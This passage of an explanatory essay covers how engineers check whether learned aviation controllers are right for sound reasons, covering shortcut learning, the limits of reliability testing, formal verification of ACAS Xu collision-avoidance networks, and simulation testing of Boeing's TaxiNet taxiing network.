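# Checking whether a learned aviation controller is right for the right reasons

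## Why a correct output does not show a sound reason

A learned controller is a trained neural network whose output steers an aircraft, either directly or through a simple control law. One kind takes in numbers, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft, and outputs a manoeuvre. Another takes in camera images and outputs a position, such as the aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centreline, which a simple control law then converts into a steering angle. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, list taxiing, landing, collision avoidance and flight control among the typical aerospace uses. Such a network can be right for a reason that will still hold at another airport, or for a reason that held only in its training data, and its score on that data does not show which.

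### How a shortcut arises

A neural network is mostly simple arithmetic, and its behaviour sits in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Engineers set the weights by training. They collect N examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights w step by step to shrink the average error:

E(w) = (1/N) × Σ error(f_w(x_i), y_i)

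Here f_w(x) is the network's output for the input x. E has no term for the reason behind an answer, so relying on any input feature that correlates with the right answer across the N examples can lower E, whether that feature is the edge of the runway or the time of day. In the set-up that Dmitriev and colleagues consider, the engineers then freeze the weights, so the aircraft carries a fixed function.

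A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but may not in operation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A small three-layer network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing once location no longer went with shape. All three rules would pass a held-out test, the usual check in machine learning, because it uses data kept back from training but collected in the same way.

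The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Psychologists encountered this problem a century earlier with a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). When shown a number on a card, the horse tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. When he wore large blinders, he was right in 89%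 of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head as the taps reached the right number.

In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peered round the edge. The horse was right in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see. An intervention (changing one feature while holding the rest fixed) is informative only if it actually removes the cue.

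The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their test scores for the class "horse" were almost equal, at 80.5% and 81.6% average precision. The one with the lower score was a Fisher vector classifier, an older statistical method that is not a neural network. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom, and an attribution map (a picture scoring how much each part of the input contributed to one output) showed that this classifier relied mainly on the tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and it labelled a photograph of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

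The neural network did not use the tag, but it had a different shortcut. Its developers had made every photograph square by repeating the border pixels as padding. Aeroplanes often appear against clear sky, so their photographs often had plain blue margins, and the network came to rely partly on those margins for the label "aeroplane". Random noise in the padding cut its "aeroplane" score sharply, while sky-blue padding raised the score for photographs with no aeroplane in them. The researchers had already looked through attribution maps for all twenty classes without noticing this, and found it only after clustering the maps by computer. Such partial reliance seems harder to catch than reliance on the horse tag, because the network also uses the right object and most of the map looks fine.

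Bigger models and more data have not solved the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines general-purpose image models that other developers build on. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on one of them, CLIP, fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every image. A COVID-19 classifier built on a medical model related to CLIP scored 88.6% on its test set, yet it wrongly classified as positive 40% of the negative scans from one of its two image sources. The underlying model was matching scans by the writing on them. An aircraft's perception network could inherit a shortcut in the same way from a model its developers did not train.

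### Two cues, worked through

Suppose a network must classify an aircraft as left or right of the centreline. Cue T is the painted line. Because the line is worn in places and sometimes wet, a network that follows it is right in only 95% of images, at every airport. Cue S is the direction of the shadows. The crew who collected the training images happened to drive most of the left-hand runs in the morning and most of the right-hand runs in the afternoon, so a network that follows the shadows is right in 98% of images at the training airports. At other airports it is right in 50%, no better than guessing.

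The developers test both networks on 10,000 held-out images. The network that uses S gets about 9,800 right and the network that uses T gets about 9,500, so anyone choosing by score picks the first. A larger test would only make them more confident in that choice, because the sampling error on the three-point gap would fall from about a quarter of a point with 10,000 images to about a fortieth of a point with a million.

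Training also favors relying on S, even when the painted line is clearly visible. If the two cues err independently, S is right and T wrong in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of the images, and T is right and S wrong in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. S is therefore right in 72% of the images where they disagree. The most accurate rule on the training airports always follows S, and adding T changes none of its answers.

At a new airport, the S network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the T network's stays at 95%. If a share q of all operation is at new airports, the S network's overall accuracy is (98 − 48q)%, which is below 95% when q exceeds 1/16. Twenty images from a new airport would probably have been enough to reveal the shortcut, since the S network would make about ten errors and the T network about one. But somebody has to think of collecting those images, and a crew that kept its morning-and-afternoon habit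 at the new airport could still miss the shortcut.

### Why more hours do not close the gap

Tolerable failure rates in aviation are so low that it would be hard to verify them by testing alone, even if the controller had learned no shortcuts. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the target for large transport aircraft is no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from dividing a safety objective of under one accident in 10 million hours among roughly 100 failure conditions, each of which could cause a fatal accident.

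Now let a system run for n hours without a failure. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the λ that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ requires n = 3 billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously, and a single failure raises the requirement. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, ran a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993)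 argue that an observer who starts out ignorant and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run another t hours without failure.

A more modest bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours to demonstrate, which a hundred aircraft flying round the clock would log in about four months. The difficulty is therefore worst for a network whose failure could bring down the aircraft, with no other safeguard to prevent it.

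The formula also assumes that the n hours come from the conditions of real operation. A controller that relies on a shortcut can succeed in the test conditions and fail in others. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to carry it over to a different one. Three billion failure-free hours at the training airports would bound the failure rate only there. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they grant that simulation makes it easier to accumulate hours, but the doubt then moves to whether the test set-up can be trusted. For a network that reads camera images, that would include whether simulated shadows fall as real ones do.

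Testing has not shown that conventional avionics software meets the 10⁻⁹ figure either, and the requirement as Littlewood and Strigini quote it excludes software faults. Regulators instead rely largely on a disciplined process for writing and checking the program. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of the more critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement-based test reaches may perform a function that no requirement calls for. In such a program, "steer left when the shadows fall to the right" would be a visible branch with no requirement behind it, and a reviewer could question it.

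In a neural network, the same rule would be spread across the weights, and Dmitriev and colleagues regard it as practically impossible to trace individual weights to functions. Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, does not help, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every input. They cite a finding that one randomly picked input reached 100% coverage. Their proposal for certifying networks under the existing standard stops at Level D, a low level of criticality at which the troublesome tracing objectives do not apply. Traced code lets a person read why a program produces a given output, which a network's weights do not, but tracing does not by itself make the code reliable. Littlewood and Strigini complain that little hard evidence exists that good practice produces very reliable systems.

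### What counts as valid grounds

A network's output rests on valid grounds when features of the situation, such as the runway's edges, meet three conditions. The features must bear on the correct action throughout the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is approved to operate. The network must use them, so that changing only those features changes the output as the task requires. They must also be sufficient for the output, meaning that if they stay fixed, changing anything else within the domain should not change the output by more than some tolerance.

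A reason can have some of these parts and lack others. The shadow-reading network uses its cue, but the cue is irrelevant at most airports. The centreline is relevant at every airport, but a network may not use it even when it is clearly visible. The aeroplane classifier used both the aeroplane and the padding, so the aeroplane alone was not sufficient for its output. A sound reason also does not guarantee a correct output, since the network that follows the painted line is still wrong on one image in twenty.

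Deciding which features belong on the list also takes judgement. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to their stars and moons example is "in the eye of the beholder". A landing network might use something real that no engineer listed, and anyone applying the list strictly would count that against it.

Evidence for the claim can be necessary or sufficient. Necessary evidence is a result that must appear if the claim is true, so its absence refutes the claim but its presence does not prove it. A good held-out score is necessary evidence. Showing that the output changes when the centreline moves is also only necessary evidence, because shadows might change the output too. Sufficient evidence would prove the claim, but it would require ruling out every other cue in every condition of the domain, which looks infeasible for camera images at present. Valentin and colleagues therefore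 set out to test necessary conditions in their study of an image-based runway landing network. Showing that a shortcut exists is much easier, and one edited photograph of a sports car was nearly enough to do so for the horse tag.

Researchers can use four kinds of check. They can change the scene and watch the output, as Pfungst did with his blinders. They can attribute the output to its inputs with a map or list of scores, which suggests where to look but does not by itself establish that changing the high-scoring inputs would alter the output. They can prove a property, such as that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Such a proof covers a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the description may not match the world. Or they can read the network's internal features by recording its activations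 (the values its internal units take for a given input) and working out which aspects of the scene these represent and which of those aspects the output depends on.

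## A collision avoidance network checked against the table it was trained to copy

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. Its predecessor, TCAS, which airliners carry today, runs on hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how even a small change to those rules can shift the collision risk and alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a large table of numbers computed in advance. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, recommends climbs and descents. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also recommends turns.

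Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) report in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that regulators have accepted ACAS X as an international standard and that ACAS Xu has flown in demonstrations on NASA's Ikhana aircraft. The neural networks discussed here are compressed copies of the tables these systems use. They are research prototypes, studied in simulation and by mathematical proof.

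### The table and the networks

The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For every state s and advisory a, a program computes a value Q(s, a) by applying this update until the numbers settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in each. R contains a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. T is the probability of moving to s′, and γ discounts future penalties. The system issues the advisory with the highest value.

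ACAS Xu uses seven inputs to choose a turn advisory for an aircraft: the range to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing, the intruder's heading relative to the advised aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

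This table takes over 2 GB, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, for a total of 13,305 adjustable numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the whole set takes under 3 MB.

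The networks copy the table well on average but much less accurately where it matters, in states where the table calls for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. The networks learned from an early version of the table, so part of this gap may reflect later changes to the table rather than poor copying.

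### Bad grounds without an irrelevant input

Range, bearing, heading and speed all affect which manoeuvre is right, unlike a copyright tag or a shadow, so a list of the inputs the network uses would reveal nothing suspicious. A bad reason here is a wrong use of a relevant input. For example, the network might turn the aircraft towards an intruder on its left, or switch from strong right to strong left when the intruder's speed changes by a few feet per second and nothing else changes.

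Responses that seem wrong by common sense can be correct. Katz, Moss and colleagues plot a simplified vertical table in which the best action just before a collision is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would avoid it by then. The advisory disappears as the danger grows, but this is correct under the table's own penalties. A system with five discrete outputs must also have abrupt changes where one advisory gives way to another.

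### Proving a property over a region

Reluplex is a solver that can prove that a network behaves as stated for every input in a region. One of the ten properties that Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested requires a strong right turn when a close intruder is coming from the left. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and no time left before vertical separation is lost. In full, the advisory must be strong right whenever:

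- the range is between 250 and 400 feet
- the bearing is between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left (about 11 to 23 degrees)
- the relative heading is between −3.141592 and −3.136592 radians, so the intruder is flying almost exactly the opposite way
- the own speed is between 100 and 400 feet per second
- the intruder's speed is between 0 and 400 feet per second.

The solver searches for a counterexample, an encounter within these limits for which strong right does not get the best score. Each hidden unit (a ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm can handle. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one.

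Reluplex avoids checking every combination of "on" and "off" units. It treats each unit's values before and after the cut-off as two separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. After splits on about 10% of the units, the states of the rest were often already determined. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. The implementation used rounded arithmetic with checks on the accumulated error, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge falls short of a full guarantee.

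The solver confirmed the strong-right property after about five and a half hours of computing. The property covers only about six billionths of the network's input range by volume, mostly because it allows the relative heading to vary by only 0.3 of a degree. The solver ran out of time before it could decide a property covering the entire range, that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

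Two of the other results show that a counterexample can reveal a fault in either the network or the expectation it was tested against. The first property was that after a weak left advisory, with a large vertical separation, the network would either continue weak left or give clear of conflict. The solver found an encounter in which it did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had also turned up this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The second property was that clear of conflict would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the expectation was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory.

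The solver can also check whether any change to the inputs up to a given size would alter the advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues ran this check on five encounters. Three passed at every size tested, and the other two passed at 0.025 but failed at 0.05. A failure may only mean that the encounter lies near a proper boundary between two advisories, so the tolerance has to be set separately for each encounter.

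### Inferring the conditions for an advisory

A solver checks only the properties that an engineer thinks to specify. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) instead used the pattern of which hidden units are on and off to extract the conditions under which a network gives a certain output.

Their toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One unit in the first layer is on when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and the other is on when x₁ + x₂ > 0. When the first is on and the second is off, the next layer receives only the value x₁ − x₂. The score for class 1 is then 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and the score for class 2 is the negative of that. Since x₁ − x₂ is positive, class 1 always has the higher score. The pattern "first on, second off" therefore guarantees class 1, and it translates into a readable condition on the inputs, x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

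For one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues ran 384,221 encounters, recorded which units were on in each layer, and trained decision trees to predict the advisory from those records. One pattern in the fifth layer accompanied the "clear of conflict" advisory in 109,417 encounters. The solver took less than five minutes to prove a tightened version of the rule that this pattern leads to that advisory. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a later tool that can also build such rules from the units' numerical values.

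Some of the conditions are sensible reasons for the output. In one case, the network gave "clear of conflict" whatever the two aircraft's speeds, as long as the range was 48,608 feet and the intruder was directly behind with a relative heading of −2.83 radians. An intruder in that position is flying roughly the opposite way, so the aircraft are moving apart and speed should not matter. Domain experts confirmed that the rule was valid and new to them. The rule is close to the earlier definition of valid grounds because it names features that are sufficient for the output and shows that others can vary freely.

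Each rule covers very few encounters, though. When the researchers translated the fifth-layer pattern back into conditions on the inputs, they proved 3,600 regions, which together covered only 5,532 of the 109,417 encounters. Nobody could review a whole network by eye this way. The patterns may be more useful for dividing a proof into smaller parts. The solver had failed to prove one property in 12 hours, but the proof took only a few hours once the researchers split it by pattern and ran the parts in parallel.

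### Following the advisories through time

Julian and Kochenderfer call input-output properties of this kind "sanity checks" because a network could satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision over several steps. They aimed to prove properties of the closed loop, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and thereby changes the next input. They used two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X: HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

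The method divides the possible encounters into small cells and then goes through these steps:

1. For each cell, a solver finds every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it.
2. Starting from all the cells in which an encounter could begin, the program works out where the aircraft could be one second later under each of those advisories.
3. It marks every cell that overlaps the result as reachable.
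4. It repeats this until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

For HorizontalCAS, a near mid-air collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation once vertical separation is lost. The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so it can overestimate which states are reachable. The modelled system is therefore safe if the method finds no reachable collision, but finding one doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

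Verifying HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion solver queries and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet under the stated assumptions. The networks matched their table in only 97.9% of states, but the proof shows that, under those assumptions, the remaining errors do not lead to a collision.

Those assumptions are strict. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second, and the own aircraft flies at 200, responds at once and turns at exactly the advised rate. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, the proof failed. They retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the proof then held with a turn-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second, whereas the model behind the table lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second. Early attempts with both aircraft at the same speed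 also failed. The VerticalCAS proof tolerated more error, holding for deviations of 5 feet per second squared from the assumed accelerations and failing at 6, though only for intruders in level flight.

The failure with a three-second pilot delay shows that sound reasons for each advisory are not enough for safety either. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and VerticalCAS advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, so VerticalCAS now advises a climb, and the pilot, again late, begins to descend. Each advisory suits the geometry at that moment, but the sequence can still end in a collision. A rule that blocks a second reversal fixed the problem. With position errors of 5% in HorizontalCAS, the proof failed in a similar way, because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right.

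### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net guarantees that the system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables and ran them on every grid point. Wherever a network's advisory differed from the table's, they stored the point with the table's advisory. In operation, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

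The horizontal networks matched the table on 99.65% of grid points on average, and the vertical ones on 97.77%. A separate store covers the points a network gets wrong, about 7,500 of 2.2 million for the horizontal system and 810,000 of 36 million for the vertical one. With network and store combined, the systems take about 5 MB and 234 MB. They agree with the table at every grid point by construction, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger store.

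Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GB or more that the full ACAS X would need. This comparison overstates the method's savings because the simplified tables are much smaller to begin with. The safety nets also keep only the best advisory and drop the scores. A plain array that did the same, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one, less than the nets take now. The researchers estimate that a more compact storage format would reduce the vertical net to about 21 MB.

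Storage becomes a problem when the method is applied at full scale. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds, and each of its networks covers 53,792 grid points. With realistic ranges of speed and distance, Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network would cover about 1.2 billion. If the error rate stayed at 0.35%, each would need about 4 million stored points. Even at 13 bytes a point, their most compact estimate for the small system, 40 networks would need over 2 GB.

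The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Bearing is sampled every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder 48,000 feet away sideways by about 3,800 feet. The original table-based system interpolates between grid points instead. An earlier safety-net study by other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

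### Whether a complete proof makes reasons unnecessary

Engineers care about a network's reasons mainly because knowing them helps predict what the network will do in untested situations. If a proof covers every situation, there is nothing left to predict. A safety net ensures that the network only receives inputs on the grid where the researchers checked it, so even if the network relies on a shortcut, the shortcut cannot fail in operation. This argument seems right for a system with a handful of inputs and a reference answer for each state.

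The same conditions also make it easier to do without the network. Boniol and colleagues encoded the advisories of the ACAS Xu turn tables exactly, as graphs of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. The five graphs take about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables, and no one has to prove that a network copied the tables correctly. The graphs leave out the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once, which requires comparing scores across intruders.

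Proving that the network agrees with the table also doesn't show that the table is right. The ACAS X table is optimal for a model in which intruders accelerate at random around a mean of zero and pilots respond after a delay drawn from a particular distribution. If real intruders behave differently, a perfect copy will repeat the table's mistakes. Studying the network's reasons is still useful here because, unlike a proof of agreement, it can produce rules that an expert can read and object to, like those Gopinath and colleagues extracted.

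Boniol and colleagues report that the table violates several of the ten Reluplex properties, and they ask whether the table or the properties should count as correct. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the violated properties concern scores, which their graphs do not store. The strong-right property also fails only in the tables for a previous advisory of weak right or strong right, whereas Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated it only for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, where the table satisfies it. The question is still fair, because a person has to decide which expectations apply in which situations and a solver cannot do it for them.

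The sensor model is another weak point. A proof about range and bearing doesn't show that the measured values are right, and Katz, Moss and colleagues note that bearing estimates from transponder signals have errors that persist over time. HorizontalCAS lost its guarantee at a position error of 5%.

The argument has almost no support for a network that reads camera images. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so a grid with only two brightness levels per pixel would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, and no table gives the right answer for each of them. Solvers can prove statements about small changes to a single image, but nobody knows how to write "the aircraft is left of the centreline" as a set of limits on pixels. For the collision avoidance network, "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates into five ranges of numbers.

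## A taxiing network tested by changing the scene in simulation

A flight simulator lets a tester describe a scene without specifying pixels. The tester sets the aircraft's position, the time of day and the weather, and the simulator draws what the camera would see. The tester can then change one of those settings, or one object in the scene, and watch where the aircraft goes. Two research groups did this with TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

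All the TaxiNet tests described here took place in simulation. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) call TaxiNet a simple prototype not meant for deployment. Boeing has also tried automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna that taxied at a NASA site in California with pilots on board, their hands mostly off the controls (Boeing, 2025). In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes Boeing's automated taxi system as experimental and based on machine learning. Boeing's account doesn't name TaxiNet, so the simulator results may not apply to the system on that aircraft.

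### From a wing camera to a steering command

TaxiNet takes an image from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. It estimates the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline in degrees (the heading error). The version that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) examined in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

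To turn the two estimates into steering, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use this control law:

u = tan(−0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error)

Here u is the aircraft's turn rate. The paper gives no unit for the number in brackets, but it is presumably degrees. In radians, the tangent would change sign at an offset of about 2.1 m, and the law would steer an aircraft further out than that away from the centreline. If u is in radians per second, the turn rate in degrees per second is almost equal to the number in brackets when that number is small.

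Offsets, headings and turns to the right are positive. If the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the centreline with its nose 3 degrees to the right, and the estimates are perfect, the number in brackets is −0.74 × 2 − 0.44 × 3 = −2.8. The aircraft turns left at about 2.8 degrees per second, back towards the centreline.

Suppose a painted stripe runs parallel to the centreline, 6 m to its right, and the network measures the offset from the stripe, so it outputs −4 m instead of 2 m. The number in brackets becomes 0.74 × 4 − 0.44 × 3 = 1.64, so the aircraft turns right at about 1.6 degrees per second. A false centreline d metres to the right of the real one shifts the command by 0.74 × d degrees per second to the right. The aircraft would eventually settle on the stripe, 6 m from the centreline, even though every command was correct for the estimates used to compute it.

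Average error doesn't show how much the errors matter in closed loop. On 11,108 images from their industrial partner, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured average errors of 1.185 m in offset and 7.86 degrees in heading. If the errors vary at random from one image to the next, they partly cancel as the aircraft moves. But if something in the scene keeps the heading estimate 7.86 degrees too high, the control law above reaches equilibrium only when the aircraft is 4.7 m to one side of the centerline.

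### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Boeing gave TaxiNet to a team at the University of California, Berkeley, without saying which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps in the data. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. A short program in the Scenic language defines the possible scenes and how likely each one is. VerifAI picks scenes from this program, and the flight simulator X-Plane renders the images and simulates the aircraft's motion.

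Fremont and colleagues varied six things:

- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain, which was zero in two-thirds of the runs
- the starting offset, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline
- the starting point, up to 2,000 m along the runway
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees to either side.

In each run, TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many runs started further out, so the team allowed the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there. VerifAI also scores how close each run came to breaking the requirement. For the "always" version, the score is 1.5 m minus the largest offset, so an aircraft that strayed 4 m would score −2.5.

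TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%. To find out whether the network or the control law caused the failures, the researchers reran the failed scenes with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the failures came from the network.

Plotting the scores against each factor showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along, where a crossing runway hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

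The third pattern was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

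To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

Changing only the shadows changed TaxiNet's steering, so by the earlier definition of valid grounds, the runway's features were not sufficient for its output. The test does not show that the network had learned the shadow as a shortcut, because it might also have gone wrong if its training images contained no such shadow for it to learn to ignore.

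### What the failures suggested about the training data

The Berkeley researchers leaned towards that second explanation. In a follow-up paper, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) take the trouble with shadows as a sign that the training images may not have covered clear afternoons.

Boeing disclosed the training parameters after the team had drawn its conclusions from the first round of experiments. The team then trained its own copy of TaxiNet and repeated everything, with qualitatively the same results. All the published figures come from this copy. The failures are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run or of Boeing's computers. But Fremont and colleagues do not publish the parameters or say whether the training data lacked clear afternoons, so that inference remains unconfirmed.

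The researchers retrained the network with the same number of images and the same training settings, but took the new images from the varied scenes in their Scenic program. The dependence on time of day and cloud disappeared. This gives some indirect support to the idea that the original images covered too few conditions, although the new set differed from the old in many ways at once.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
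|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied scenes, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied scenes, spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Varied scenes, with more from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs, the gap between 82% and 83% is within sampling error. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% looks too large to be sampling error, but random variation between training runs might account for part of it.

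The runway crossing remained a problem. For the last network in the table, the team took 50% of the training images from the 400 m around the crossing, up from 20%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. This network also did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

Adding images of a known failure could even lower the network's score. The researchers took the network that had scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more images. Its score rose to 85% when the extra images were ordinary varied scenes, but fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing.

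These scores also share a weakness with held-out tests, because the same Scenic program generated the scenes for both retraining and testing. They show only that the new networks perform better on scenes of that kind on that runway. Even on these scenes, the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

They had originally varied a seventh element, a tyre mark drawn on the runway, but dropped it because its position and appearance made a negligible difference. While building a monitor to decide when a human should take over from TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues later found that tyre marks could matter a great deal. In many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline and the network's estimates were wrong.

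The two results are compatible because a single mark that leaves the centreline visible is a different test from a long stretch that hides it. The 1,000-foot markers are also about 305 m along the runway, within the first 400 m, where the retrained networks in the 2020 study did badly. Skid marks may be part of the reason, although the two studies may not have used the same copy of the network.

### Finding every start that ends off the runway

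Random runs can miss failures that occur only from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal instead set out to map all the starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway, a set called the backward reachable tube. Like the Berkeley team, they used a network called TaxiNet, trained on X-Plane images, but it may not have been the same copy.

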